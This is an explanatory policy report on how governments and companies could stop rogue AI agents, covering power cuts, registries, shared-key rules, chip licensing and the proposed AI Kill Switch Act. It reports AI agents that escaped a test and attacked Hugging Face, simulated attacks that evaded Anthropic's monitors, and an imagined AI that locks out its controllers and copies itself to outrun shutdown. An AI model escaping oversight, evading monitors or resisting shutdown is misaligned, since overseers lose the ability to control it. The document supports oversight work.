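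Electricity law doesn't provide for the sudden, urgent disconnection of an industrial site, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). It also doesn't anticipate that autonomous activity inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, and Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if private companies refuse to act. But a rogue agent might have copied itself elsewhere by the time a judge ruled.

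A determined administration might not wait for a judge. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump had the Energy Department use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration willing to stretch the law that far might also try to use it to cut off a data centre's power. But keeping a power plant open is very different from cutting off a customer, and a utility might well ask a court whether such an order was lawful before obeying it. Colgan and colleagues' finding is about what officials could do quickly and lawfully, so it doesn't rule out an improvised order that a utility chooses to follow.

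Electricity may be more useful for finding agents than for stopping them. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that energy regulation could also make companies disclose more about their infrastructure. According to the essay, this approach would probably work best for large, visible facilities that need official permission. A register of big electricity users would help officials find a major inference site, but would be little help in finding a few rented machines in an ordinary building.

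Cutting power beyond a single building also does much more harm. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes of severity and reserves the shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, for the worst class. In that class, an uncontained system could threaten humanity's survival, but a widespread power cut could also kill people who depend on life-support equipment.

### What changes with many agents

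The agent in the Brown scenario has one deployer and is in one building, but the agents in a large population may belong to thousands of deployers, and no one has a complete list of them. Developers, deployers, cloud providers and the websites under attack each have only part of the information. A responder would have to combine their records during the emergency, and the companies may be unable or unwilling to share them.

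Revoking credentials is complicated because they don't correspond one-to-one with agents. Ten agents may share a company login with employees, so revoking it stops all ten agents and some of the employees too. A single agent may also hold logins to a hundred services, each of which has to revoke its own. In the Brown scenario, investigators would have to identify and contact a few hundred organizations to cut off one agent's access.

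Monitoring can help identify the agents that need stopping, but it misses some. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by running each of 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so the results don't measure how often its monitors miss ordinary misbehavior. They do show why responders shouldn't assume they have found every agent that needs stopping.

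*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four crisis exercises in which participants had to deal with a population of uncontrolled AI agents. The research organization RAND ran the two-hour exercises. It selected participants for their careers and institutional experience and had them play senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, the country was under a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second half, set about a week later, the players learned that the agents had caused the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world.

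The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, and some of those responses were incompatible. They also wanted a plan and the means to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and thought the United States had neither. They expected the government to depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing. The exercises are some evidence of what people with relevant experience would find missing if such an attack happened, but not of how likely one is, because the scenario was extreme and invented.

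In a separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had found similar gaps. They reported no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment might not work if AI systems gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. Their recommendations include tracking computing resources, agreeing in advance on when to escalate, and holding regular exercises. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, made a similar point to Hall, saying that companies that haven't decided beforehand how to respond have "no prayer in a kill switch system."

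Stopping every agent may not always be necessary. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, from accidental ones, such as agents competing for resources faster than people can supervise them. Breaking the link through which the agents affect one another can end an accidental incident. Gruetzemacher recommends doing this with automatic circuit breakers, which act immediately and are easy to reset. For adversarial incidents, he recommends that people authorize increasingly severe steps, because circuit breakers are less suitable for a system that may adapt to them.

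### Identifiers and registries

A population of agents is easier to stop if its members are labeled in advance. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier can pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other planes of the same type. They hoped to address, among other problems, the risk that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

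Such a scheme needs an identifier for each agent and a registry. The identifier would accompany the agent's requests, so that a bank or website could see it. The registry would link the identifier to a record of the model and its version, the developer, the deployer, the account responsible for the agent, and an emergency contact who could stop the agent. The record could also list the agent's permissions, any safety tests it had passed and any earlier incidents.

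A public authority could keep the whole registry, which would make searching it fast in an emergency. But the authority would hold a record of who uses which agents, and with personal agents that record could reveal a great deal about people's lives. It would also attract thieves. Developers and deployers could instead keep the detailed records, while the public registry held only enough to show which company to call. This would be slower but would expose less personal information. A registry of deployers would also be much easier to keep up to date than one of individual agents, some of which exist for only a few minutes.

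A registry could be used to stop agents by marking their identifiers as revoked. Banks and websites could then refuse to deal with those agents, much as web browsers reject a security certificate after its issuer withdraws it. Revoking a deployer's identifiers would restrict all of its agents across many services at once, without anyone having to contact each service. This would work only if those services checked the registry and turned away agents without identifiers.

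A registry's main weakness is that the most dangerous agents may be the least likely to carry a valid identifier. Criminals won't register honestly, and people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can ignore the scheme. An agent using a stolen login may look like the login's owner. OpenAI might also not have given identifiers to the test agents in the July incident, because it didn't intend them to reach the internet. A registry would be most useful for faulty or hijacked agents whose deployers are willing to cooperate, and these could still make up a large part of a population.

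### Open weights and foreign servers

If the developer of an open-weight model shuts down its own copies, other people's copies keep running. Somani and colleagues point out that such models are also harder to monitor, because people can modify them with little oversight. Responders would have to work through the companies that host the copies, the accounts and payment services the agents use, or the networks that connect the agents. This could stop much of the population if most copies run on a few large cloud services, but it would miss agents on private machines.

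People who run servers abroad may be able to stop an agent, but they have no duty to obey a foreign government. An American order could, at least in principle, bind an American company wherever it operates. Officials would need help from the local government to stop an agent on a foreign company's servers.

Some governments have begun preparing for AI emergencies at home. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This suggests that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but the plan does not commit either China or the United States to act on a request from the other.

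A proposed EU law would put more systems beyond the reach of foreign orders. According to an article in Lawfare, it would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, and government agencies would have to match their sensitive work to a suitable level. The lowest level requires infrastructure located in the EU, and the highest requires full control of the supply chain, free of interference from other countries. Europeans have good reason to want this after a US order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. But Washington could not stop services at the highest level even if it had a sound reason to, so Europe would need its own way to shut them down.

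A few measures could in theory reach agents everywhere. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might carry out alone against a catastrophic threat. One was to detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. He estimated that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

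Shutting down the global internet would hinder a rogue AI's spread, but it would also disrupt essential services, and it would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. Vermeer's third option, using specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue one, is still speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but told Hall they could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far.

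### When the survivors multiply

A stop that misses some agents may work only briefly. The missed agents might copy themselves, or the people running them might open new accounts and start more. The same problem occurs with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

Suppose each order stops a share *c* of the running copies, and the survivors multiply by a factor *R* before the next order. A population of *N* copies falls to (1 − *c*) × *N* and then grows to *R* × (1 − *c*) × *N*. It shrinks from one order to the next only if *R* × (1 − *c*) is less than 1, so *c* must be greater than 1 − 1/*R*.

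If each order stops 90% of the agents running, the first will reduce 1,200 agents to 120. If these triple before the next order, there will be 360. If they multiply by 12, there will be 1,440, more than at the start.

| Copies running just before | *R* = 3 | *R* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Second order | 360 | 1,440 |
| Third order | 108 | 1,728 |
| Fourth order | 32 | 2,074 |

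If *R* is 3, an order that stops more than 67% of the copies will shrink the population. If *R* is 12, the threshold is about 92%, so stopping 90% is not quite enough.

More frequent orders can make up for an incomplete stop. Suppose the twelvefold growth happens steadily over a week. If officials issue an order every half-week, the survivors multiply by only about 3.5 between orders, and the share of copies each order must stop to prevent growth falls to 71%. Half-weekly orders that each stop 90% would leave about 144 copies after a week, compared with 1,440 under weekly orders.

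Real populations would not behave so regularly. The first order would probably catch the agents that are easiest to find, so later orders might stop a smaller share. Growth might also slow as the agents ran out of computers and accounts. A shrinking population can recover if officials lift containment measures too early, which is why Gruetzemacher insists on eliminating the threat first. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

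The formula does not apply when every copy runs on one provider's servers, because the provider can stop inference for all of them at once, leaving none to replicate. OpenAI was running all of the roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate in July, so it could have stopped them this way.

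## Should the regulator press the button or order someone else to?

A regulator can stop an AI system by ordering a company to shut it down or by using its own kill switch. An order leaves the work to people who know the system, but they may refuse, be hard to reach or have lost control of their own machines. A switch held by the regulator avoids those problems, but officials could misuse it or someone could steal it.

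### Orders to developers

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to stop an AI system, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The developer's engineers would then slow the system or shut it down. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that recommendations California's governor released in November would also let state officials order an immediate shutdown.

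An order to the developer stops only systems the developer controls, but it gives the company's engineers a chance to spot mistakes. If officials name the wrong version of a model, or don't know that a hospital depends on it, the engineers can warn them before anything is shut down.

If the company refuses, the authority can seek penalties or go to court, but both take time. Meanwhile, the authority would have to turn to whoever runs the servers. The law could require each developer to name an emergency contact and several deputies, so that hours aren't lost because nobody answers the phone. These contacts could check that an order was genuine by calling back on a number agreed in advance.

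Officials could check part of the result themselves by sending requests to the model from an ordinary account. If the requests fail, the public service is off, but copies may still be running inside the company, as OpenAI found in late July. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions officials may need to answer when they issue an order.

California is considering whether to require AI companies to let independent third parties work inside them and verify their safety procedures, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Inspectors who already knew a company's systems would be well placed to check that a shutdown was complete.

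### Orders to data centres

A cloud provider or data-centre operator may still be able to act when the developer won't or can't. An amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let a minister who decided there was an emergency direct the operator to shut down a data centre or an AI system in it. The operator would need secure communication channels and the necessary equipment in place beforehand. Before reopening, it would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

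An operator that broke these rules would commit an offence. The minister, or someone the minister designated, could then close the premises or turn the systems off. Sobel's scheme starts with orders but has direct control as a fallback.

It is easier to confirm that a data center is off than that every copy of a program has stopped, because the electricity meter shows whether the machines are drawing power. But the agents may have moved to another data center, so shutting one down doesn't prove that they have stopped.

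Eleven MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In September the government rejected a kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is a good objection to a national ban on a model that anyone can reach from abroad, but it is weaker when the dangerous agent runs in a British data centre, where a local shutdown could at least interrupt it.

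### Controls in outside hands

In an emergency, an agency with its own kill switch could shut down an AI agent even if the company's staff refused, were asleep or had lost their access to an intruder. An official would send a digitally signed command to equipment at the data centre, and the equipment would cut off inference or power and send back a status message.

However, the equipment would sit on the company's premises, where staff or an intruder could disconnect it. The agency would need an alarm for lost connections and people it could send to the site. It would also have to check the result from outside, because an intruder might forge the status message. The agency would need enough expertise to choose the right command, since no engineer at the company could question it first.

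The agency could instead give control of the kill switch to an independent custodian, a body that neither builds AI nor answers to a minister. The agency, the developer or the victim of an attack would send the custodian evidence. If the evidence met criteria written in advance, the custodian would send the shutdown command and check that the system had stopped. If the custodian refused or didn't answer, the agency could still order the developer to shut the system down.

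Detailed plans for such a custodian are hard to find. California's inspectors would resemble one in some ways, but they would verify safety work rather than operate a switch. A custodian would also need funding that didn't affect its judgment. It might hesitate to stop developers' products if they paid its fees, or to refuse a ministry's requests if the ministry set its budget.

### How many people must agree?

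Several parties can share the power to stop a system. Each holds a digital key, and the equipment carries out a command only if enough of them sign it. Engineers call this an *m*-of-*n* rule, where *n* is the number of key-holders and *m* is the number who must sign.

Suppose an agency, a developer and a custodian each hold one key. In a real emergency, each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, and those who answer always agree to the stop. When someone requests an unjustified stop, each has a 5% chance of being persuaded. Suppose also that these failures are independent.

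If two of the three must agree, a necessary stop fails when at least two holders are unavailable. The chance that exactly two are unavailable is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are unavailable is 0.1³, or 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation with 5% in place of 10% gives a 0.7% chance that at least two holders wrongly agree.

| Who must agree (illustrative figures) | Fails when needed | Misfires when asked wrongly |
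|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 5% |
| One of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Letting any one of three holders act alone almost guarantees that someone will be available in an emergency, but it gives a mistaken or dishonest request three chances to succeed. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates wrongful shutdowns but fails in more than a quarter of real emergencies. Requiring two of three works better than a single holder on both counts, and three of five works better still but requires more phone calls.

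Mistaken requests may be much more common than real emergencies. If there were 100 for every emergency, a one-of-three rule would cause about 14 needless shutdowns per emergency, while a two-of-three rule would cause fewer than one.

These figures are too optimistic if the holders' failures are linked. All three may depend on the same company's report, so one false report could fool them all. The attack that makes a shutdown necessary might also take down the phone network they share. A president could pressure all three, and each may approve a request carelessly, assuming the others have checked it.

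Even a small correlation between the holders' errors can make misfires much more common. Suppose that in 2% of mistaken requests a convincing forgery fools every holder, while each holder's overall chance of being fooled remains 5%. The two-of-three rule now misfires 2.3% of the time instead of 0.7%. A three-of-three rule misfires 2% of the time, about 160 times as often as before. Adding more holders would not bring the rate below 2%, because the forgery would fool them too. Giving the holders separate sources of evidence and separate means of communication would help more.

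The rule could also depend on how drastic the measure is. For example, one holder might be able to slow a system or pause it for an hour, while a longer shutdown would need two holders. That would leave time to consult the others without letting one person impose a long outage.

### Permission that expires

All the designs so far require someone to send a command. A regulator could instead give systems permission to run for a limited time and stop them by not renewing that permission. Most proposals of this kind put the control in AI chips and focus mainly on training new models, but agents also need chips to run.

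Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version called offline licensing. It works as follows:

1. A chip owner applies to the regulator, which decides whether to grant a license.
2. The license is a small file containing the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works. The regulator signs the file with a secret digital key.
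3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the license is meant for this chip and that the owner hasn't used it before.
4. The chip runs normally while a meter counts down the allowance.
5. At zero, the chip halts. It does no more work until the owner supplies a new license.

The chip will stop even if the owner refuses. But if the regulator is unreachable, law-abiding owners' chips will also stop once their licenses run out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version that would let a chip without a license keep running at reduced capacity.

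Refusing to renew licenses stops chips slowly. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If a license lasts for a time *T* and chips renew at different moments, a refusal to renew stops the average chip after *T*/2 and takes up to *T* to stop them all. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so week-long licenses would have left many of the attackers' chips running throughout. Owners could also stockpile licenses, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof from the chip that it has used its old licenses before they issue more.

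Shorter licenses would stop chips faster, but a chip has to store a record of the licenses it has used, and Petrie thinks current chips may have secure memory for only tens or hundreds of entries. With room for 100 licenses and a working life of five years, each license would have to last about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could request new authorization whenever it needed more time. The one-minute permission that Nitzberg described to Hall is an extreme version of this.

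A license also can't be used to stop a rogue agent without stopping a hospital's agent on the same chip. It is therefore better suited to stolen chips or an operator who refuses to cooperate than to a few bad agents on a large cloud service. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a pause button that governments or an international body could use to halt AI development that needs a lot of computing power.

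An authority that grants licenses case by case can single out a particular company. This is useful against a developer that breaks the law, but it also makes arbitrary decisions easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that if chips enforce the same rules for everyone, whoever writes the rules can't easily target one company. Petrie would probably not let chipmakers decide who gets a license, because they might approve customers just to avoid bad publicity, but chipmakers could distribute licenses that the regulator had approved.

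Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a robust version in about six months and install it on some existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software built into a device. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 chip already had the most important security features. The firmware version would still be vulnerable to physical tampering, though Petrie thought tampering with thousands of chips might be expensive and difficult.

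### What if someone steals the switch?

The Center for Data Innovation warned that a remote switch would attract hackers. Its owners must protect it every day because a thief needs to succeed only once. A hostile government could secretly steal access and save it for a crisis.

A thief could also use the switch to disable AI that defends against attacks. Companies increasingly rely on AI for security, and Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion in July. A thief who could shut down the model behind such monitoring would weaken many companies' defences just as an attack began.

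The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (July 2026) imagines an AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The article argues that a kill switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. Written by people who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, it favors rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

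CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the bill's requirement a "backdoor", meaning a deliberate weakness that defenders will usually fail to protect. It argues that as agents spread into banks, power grids and water systems, the bill would build a point of failure into all of them. It also argues that foreign governments probably wouldn't want to run American agents that someone could switch off remotely.

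The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, encrypted phone calls. Each chip had a key that could unlock its calls, and two government agencies each held half of that key, so neither could listen in alone. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could forge the part of the message that identified the key, which let them keep the encryption while locking the government out. CyberScoop misdescribes the flaw as letting unauthorized parties exploit the backdoor. The episode is better evidence that people can evade a built-in control than that thieves will take it over.

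*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Harold Abelson and 14 other security specialists, warned that giving police access to encrypted messages would make systems more complicated, and so more likely to contain flaws, and that attackers would target whoever held the keys. It also asked what would happen when other governments demanded the same access, a question that applies to kill switches too. If 50 countries each had a switch for the same model, and each switch had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40%.

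The Salt Typhoon intrusions show that attackers go after built-in access. A 1994 US law requires phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps for the authorities. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The hackers also took much other information, so the wiretap systems were not their only way of spying on Americans.

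All three cases concern secrecy, whereas a kill switch affects whether a system is available. CyberScoop acknowledges this limit to its analogy. A spy can use stolen wiretap access for months without anyone noticing, but people notice at once when a major AI model goes down, and the company can investigate and restore service. That makes a stolen kill switch less useful for spying, but not for an attack that needs only a few hours of confusion.

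The objection also applies much more strongly to some designs than to others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off, so an attacker who takes over those servers may be able to switch it off too, with or without a law. A shutdown order adds an official message, which the company's staff can check before they act. Direct control and chip licenses add a new way for outsiders to stop the system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* relies on orders, so "backdoor" is a poor description of it, although a developer might comply by building one powerful central control instead of several smaller ones.

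If an AI locks out its controllers, a switch that depends on the same passwords would be useless, but a separate control, perhaps at the data centre, might still work. Shared keys would make such a control harder to steal, since a thief would need several. Limiting each command to one model or one region would reduce the damage from a theft. Hospitals and security teams could keep a backup that runs on a different company's model.

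### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which makes the most widely used AI chips, opposes kill switches in hardware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), a post on the company's blog, David Reber Jr. writes that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber argues that one would be a single point of failure and a permanent flaw. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He accepts optional software features, such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user controls them.

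Much of the post is about controls that work without the user's knowledge, whereas offline licensing would be public and owners would know when their licenses expired. Because Petrie's version is firmware, engineers could also correct some flaws with an update. But there would still be a single point of failure, since anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licenses to criminals. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of them.

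Nvidia's H100 already starts up only with firmware it can verify as genuine, and Petrie warns that a thief with the manufacturer's signing key could make altered firmware look legitimate. Petrie also notes that Nvidia introduced restrictions on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which were probably more complicated than a simple license check. Nvidia has therefore accepted some built-in limits that it chose itself. It objects to letting outsiders control such limits partly because foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can disable. However, Petrie suggests that licensing might let Nvidia sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

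### Drills and tests

An untested kill switch may fail when needed. Sobel's amendment would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises to check that they can receive a minister's order and carry it out safely. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would also require outside audits.

A useful drill starts with an order sent at a time the staff don't know in advance. Observers record how long the staff take to get the order to the right person, confirm that it is genuine and stop the last copy of the agent. The observers then search for copies the company missed, check that dependent services have moved to their backups, and time the restart. To avoid harming customers, a company could practise first on a test system and then on a small share of its real traffic.

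Key-holders need drills too. Unannounced calls at night and on holidays would show how often each is unavailable, which the earlier example assumed to be 10% of the time. Examiners could also send them forged or badly supported requests to see who approves them. Sending the same forgery to every key-holder would show whether their mistakes are independent.

Outside experts should also try to defeat the controls. Axios reported that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test of a kill switch could include attempts to block it or trigger it without permission.

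A company needs many drills to show that a switch is very reliable. A switch that fails 10% of the time would still pass 30 drills in a row about 4% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with similar confidence, the company would need about 300 successes in a row. That many full shutdowns would be impractical, though the company could quickly run that many automated tests on small groups of agents. But the results would apply mainly to ordinary agents, because an AI that was trying to avoid shutdown might behave differently in a real emergency.

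## What powers do governments have, and which have been proposed?

The United States has no law written for stopping a dangerous AI system. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework, so state laws and general statutes govern AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department used one of those general statutes, an export law, against two Anthropic models. The European Union and China have AI laws that let officials take a system off the market, but these laws suit a defective product better than an emergency that unfolds over hours.

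The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' draft of 13 July is only 15 pages long, and much of it depends on rules that officials have yet to write.

### Which companies would the House bill cover?

The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

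The bill would impose duties only on companies that offer an AI system to others, for example as a hosted service, and meet both a cost and a revenue test. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The revenue test would probably limit the bill to major developers and builders of AI systems, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

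The cost test uses the "prevailing" price of cloud computing, which could mean the price when the company trained the model or the price today. If it means today's price, the bill could stop covering a model because computing got cheaper. A model trained with $150 million worth of computing would count as a $75 million model after prices halved, though it would be no less dangerous.

The draft's revenue test could leave new products uncovered at first, because revenue from "such technology" could mean revenue from each product separately or from all of a company's large AI systems. Meta launched its Muse agents in September 2026. Under the first reading, Meta could have had no duties for Muse before 2027, and would have them then only if Muse had earned $500 million in its first four months. Under the second, the duties might apply from the day of launch. Muse passed 10 million accounts in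 six weeks, so under the first reading a very large number of agents could be running before the law applied to them.

The bill could also cover companies that build products on someone else's model, because it applies to anyone who operates a system that incorporates a sufficiently expensive one. HubSpot, whose agents run on OpenAI's models, would qualify if it earned $500 million a year from those agents. It would then have to be able to stop inference on a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, but it could only cut its own connection to that model. CISA would have to decide whether that was enough.

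The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) and other structured testing. The bill also covers only systems a company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

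The government could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they broke into another company's computers. The draft defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, and this environment was plainly no longer controlled. The government could add that a version of GPT took part alongside the unreleased model. But the draft does not require "other structured testing" to happen in a controlled environment, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the exclusion applied. Congress could fix this weakness, which affects the bill's best-known example, by adding that the exclusion ends once a system affects anything outside the test.

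CISA could close some of these gaps. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. It would weigh the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also consider how developers release their model weights, so a later rule might cover the open-weight models that Lieu says the present text leaves out. Roll Call reports that CISA would decide which incidents count, but the sponsors' draft gives it no power to change the definition of an incident.

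### What would a company have to be able to do?

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference on the system
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The power to suspend a single account is the most precise of these and has the widest purpose. A company would have to be able to suspend any access that it or the Secretary identifies as risking a serious incident, a violation of law, or a violation of the company's own terms of service. Officials could order the company to suspend particular customers, as well as to stop the model, but only after a finding that a serious incident has occurred.

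The bill commits less firmly to the graduated response described earlier, which runs from throttling to a full shutdown, than its sponsors' publicity suggests. CISA must consider whether to require it and whether each measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it may decide against requiring it. The Secretary could still order a slowdown in an emergency, because emergency orders may require any action proportionate to the incident. But a company that had never built a way to slow its system might only be able to leave it on or turn it off.

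CISA's binding rules are due after 90 days, but its voluntary standards for how to shut a system down are due after 180. Unless the rules allow extra time, a company could have to build its controls three months before it sees the government's advice on how to build them.

TJ Marlin, chief executive of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports such a law in principle. He told Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a switch must cut off the agent's means of acting on other systems as well as halt the model's reasoning. None of the bill's four capabilities covers the passwords an agent holds at other companies or the software it has left running on their machines. The order's flexible wording might let the Secretary tell a developer to revoke credentials the developer controls, but not those issued by a bank or an email provider.

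The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is too slow to support an emergency power. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents were probably the ones Hugging Face was investigating, and by 29 July it had shut down the last version it knew of. If the bill had applied and OpenAI had used all 15 days, officials would have received the report on 4 August, at least six days after that shutdown.

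### How would an emergency order work?

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets out this sequence:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred. Neither of them has a veto.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.
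3. The company's own staff carry out the order. As soon as practicable, the company also preserves the model weights and the system's telemetry, which is the automatic record of how it has been running. It tells operators and users, as far as it can, how the order may affect them, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
4. CISA checks this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
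5. The Secretary reports to Congress on the finding behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned.

The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, not on a prediction alone, but the incident need not have hurt anyone. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk, but the bill's text is broader. A system that hides its actions from a monitor could also qualify, which would let officials intervene before any damage occurs.

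CISA inspects only after the company has reported that it has complied. The draft sets no deadline for the inspection or for the report to Congress. It also puts no separate duty on data-centre operators, so officials have no one else to order to act if the developer has lost control of its own machines. A large cloud company that sells access to the same model might also count as a covered company, and the Secretary could then order it to stop the copies it hosts. A firm that only rents out the building could not receive such an order.

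A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no reply counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout, so a company that petitions at the last moment could be under it for a week before the petition is decided.

The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. The company could do so immediately, because the bill doesn't require it to petition the Secretary first. Appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's decision while they consider it, and the draft doesn't take that power away, but the company would have to persuade the judges to use it.

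Only the company that receives the order can use these procedures. A hospital that loses its agents has no right under the bill to ask for an exception. The draft also sets no expiry date for orders and no procedure for restarting a system, so an order would presumably last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. An expiry date is perhaps the easiest missing provision to add, since a rule that an order lapses after a few days unless the Secretary renews it would add little work during a real emergency.

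### What would it cost to disobey?

A company without the required capabilities would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The penalty would be up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, whether by refusing to stop a system, failing to preserve the weights or failing to notify users.

A fine of $20 million a day exceeds daily revenue only for companies earning less than about $7.3 billion a year. For a company just above the revenue threshold, it is nearly 15 times the $1.4 million the company earns each day from the system. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, it is about 15% of daily revenue.

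With a profit margin of 10%, the company with $50 billion in annual revenue would make less than $14 million a day, and defiance would lose it money. With a margin of 30%, it would make about $41 million a day and could pay the maximum fine out of profit. The fine is therefore weakest against the companies with the most customers and, probably, the most agents.

The penalty would also be slow to impose, because the Secretary would first have to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and consider the gravity of the violation, any earlier ones, and whether the company acted in good faith or reported itself. A lawsuit would probably be faster. The Secretary could refer a violation, or one about to happen, to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal judge to order compliance. A company that ignored the order would risk penalties for contempt of court, to which the bill's limits don't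 apply.

A clause near the end of the draft could undo much of this. Under it, a violation that is trivial or results from a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for a late form. But if the Secretary orders a shutdown and the control fails, the agents could run for two more days while engineers repair it, and the company appears to owe nothing if the failure counts as a technical defect.

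The clause also discourages companies from testing their switches, since the 30 days begin only when the company discovers the defect. The bill requires an audit only after an order, and it doesn't require drills, although CISA's rules might. Congress could limit the clause to violations found before an emergency, which would give companies a reason to look for faults early.

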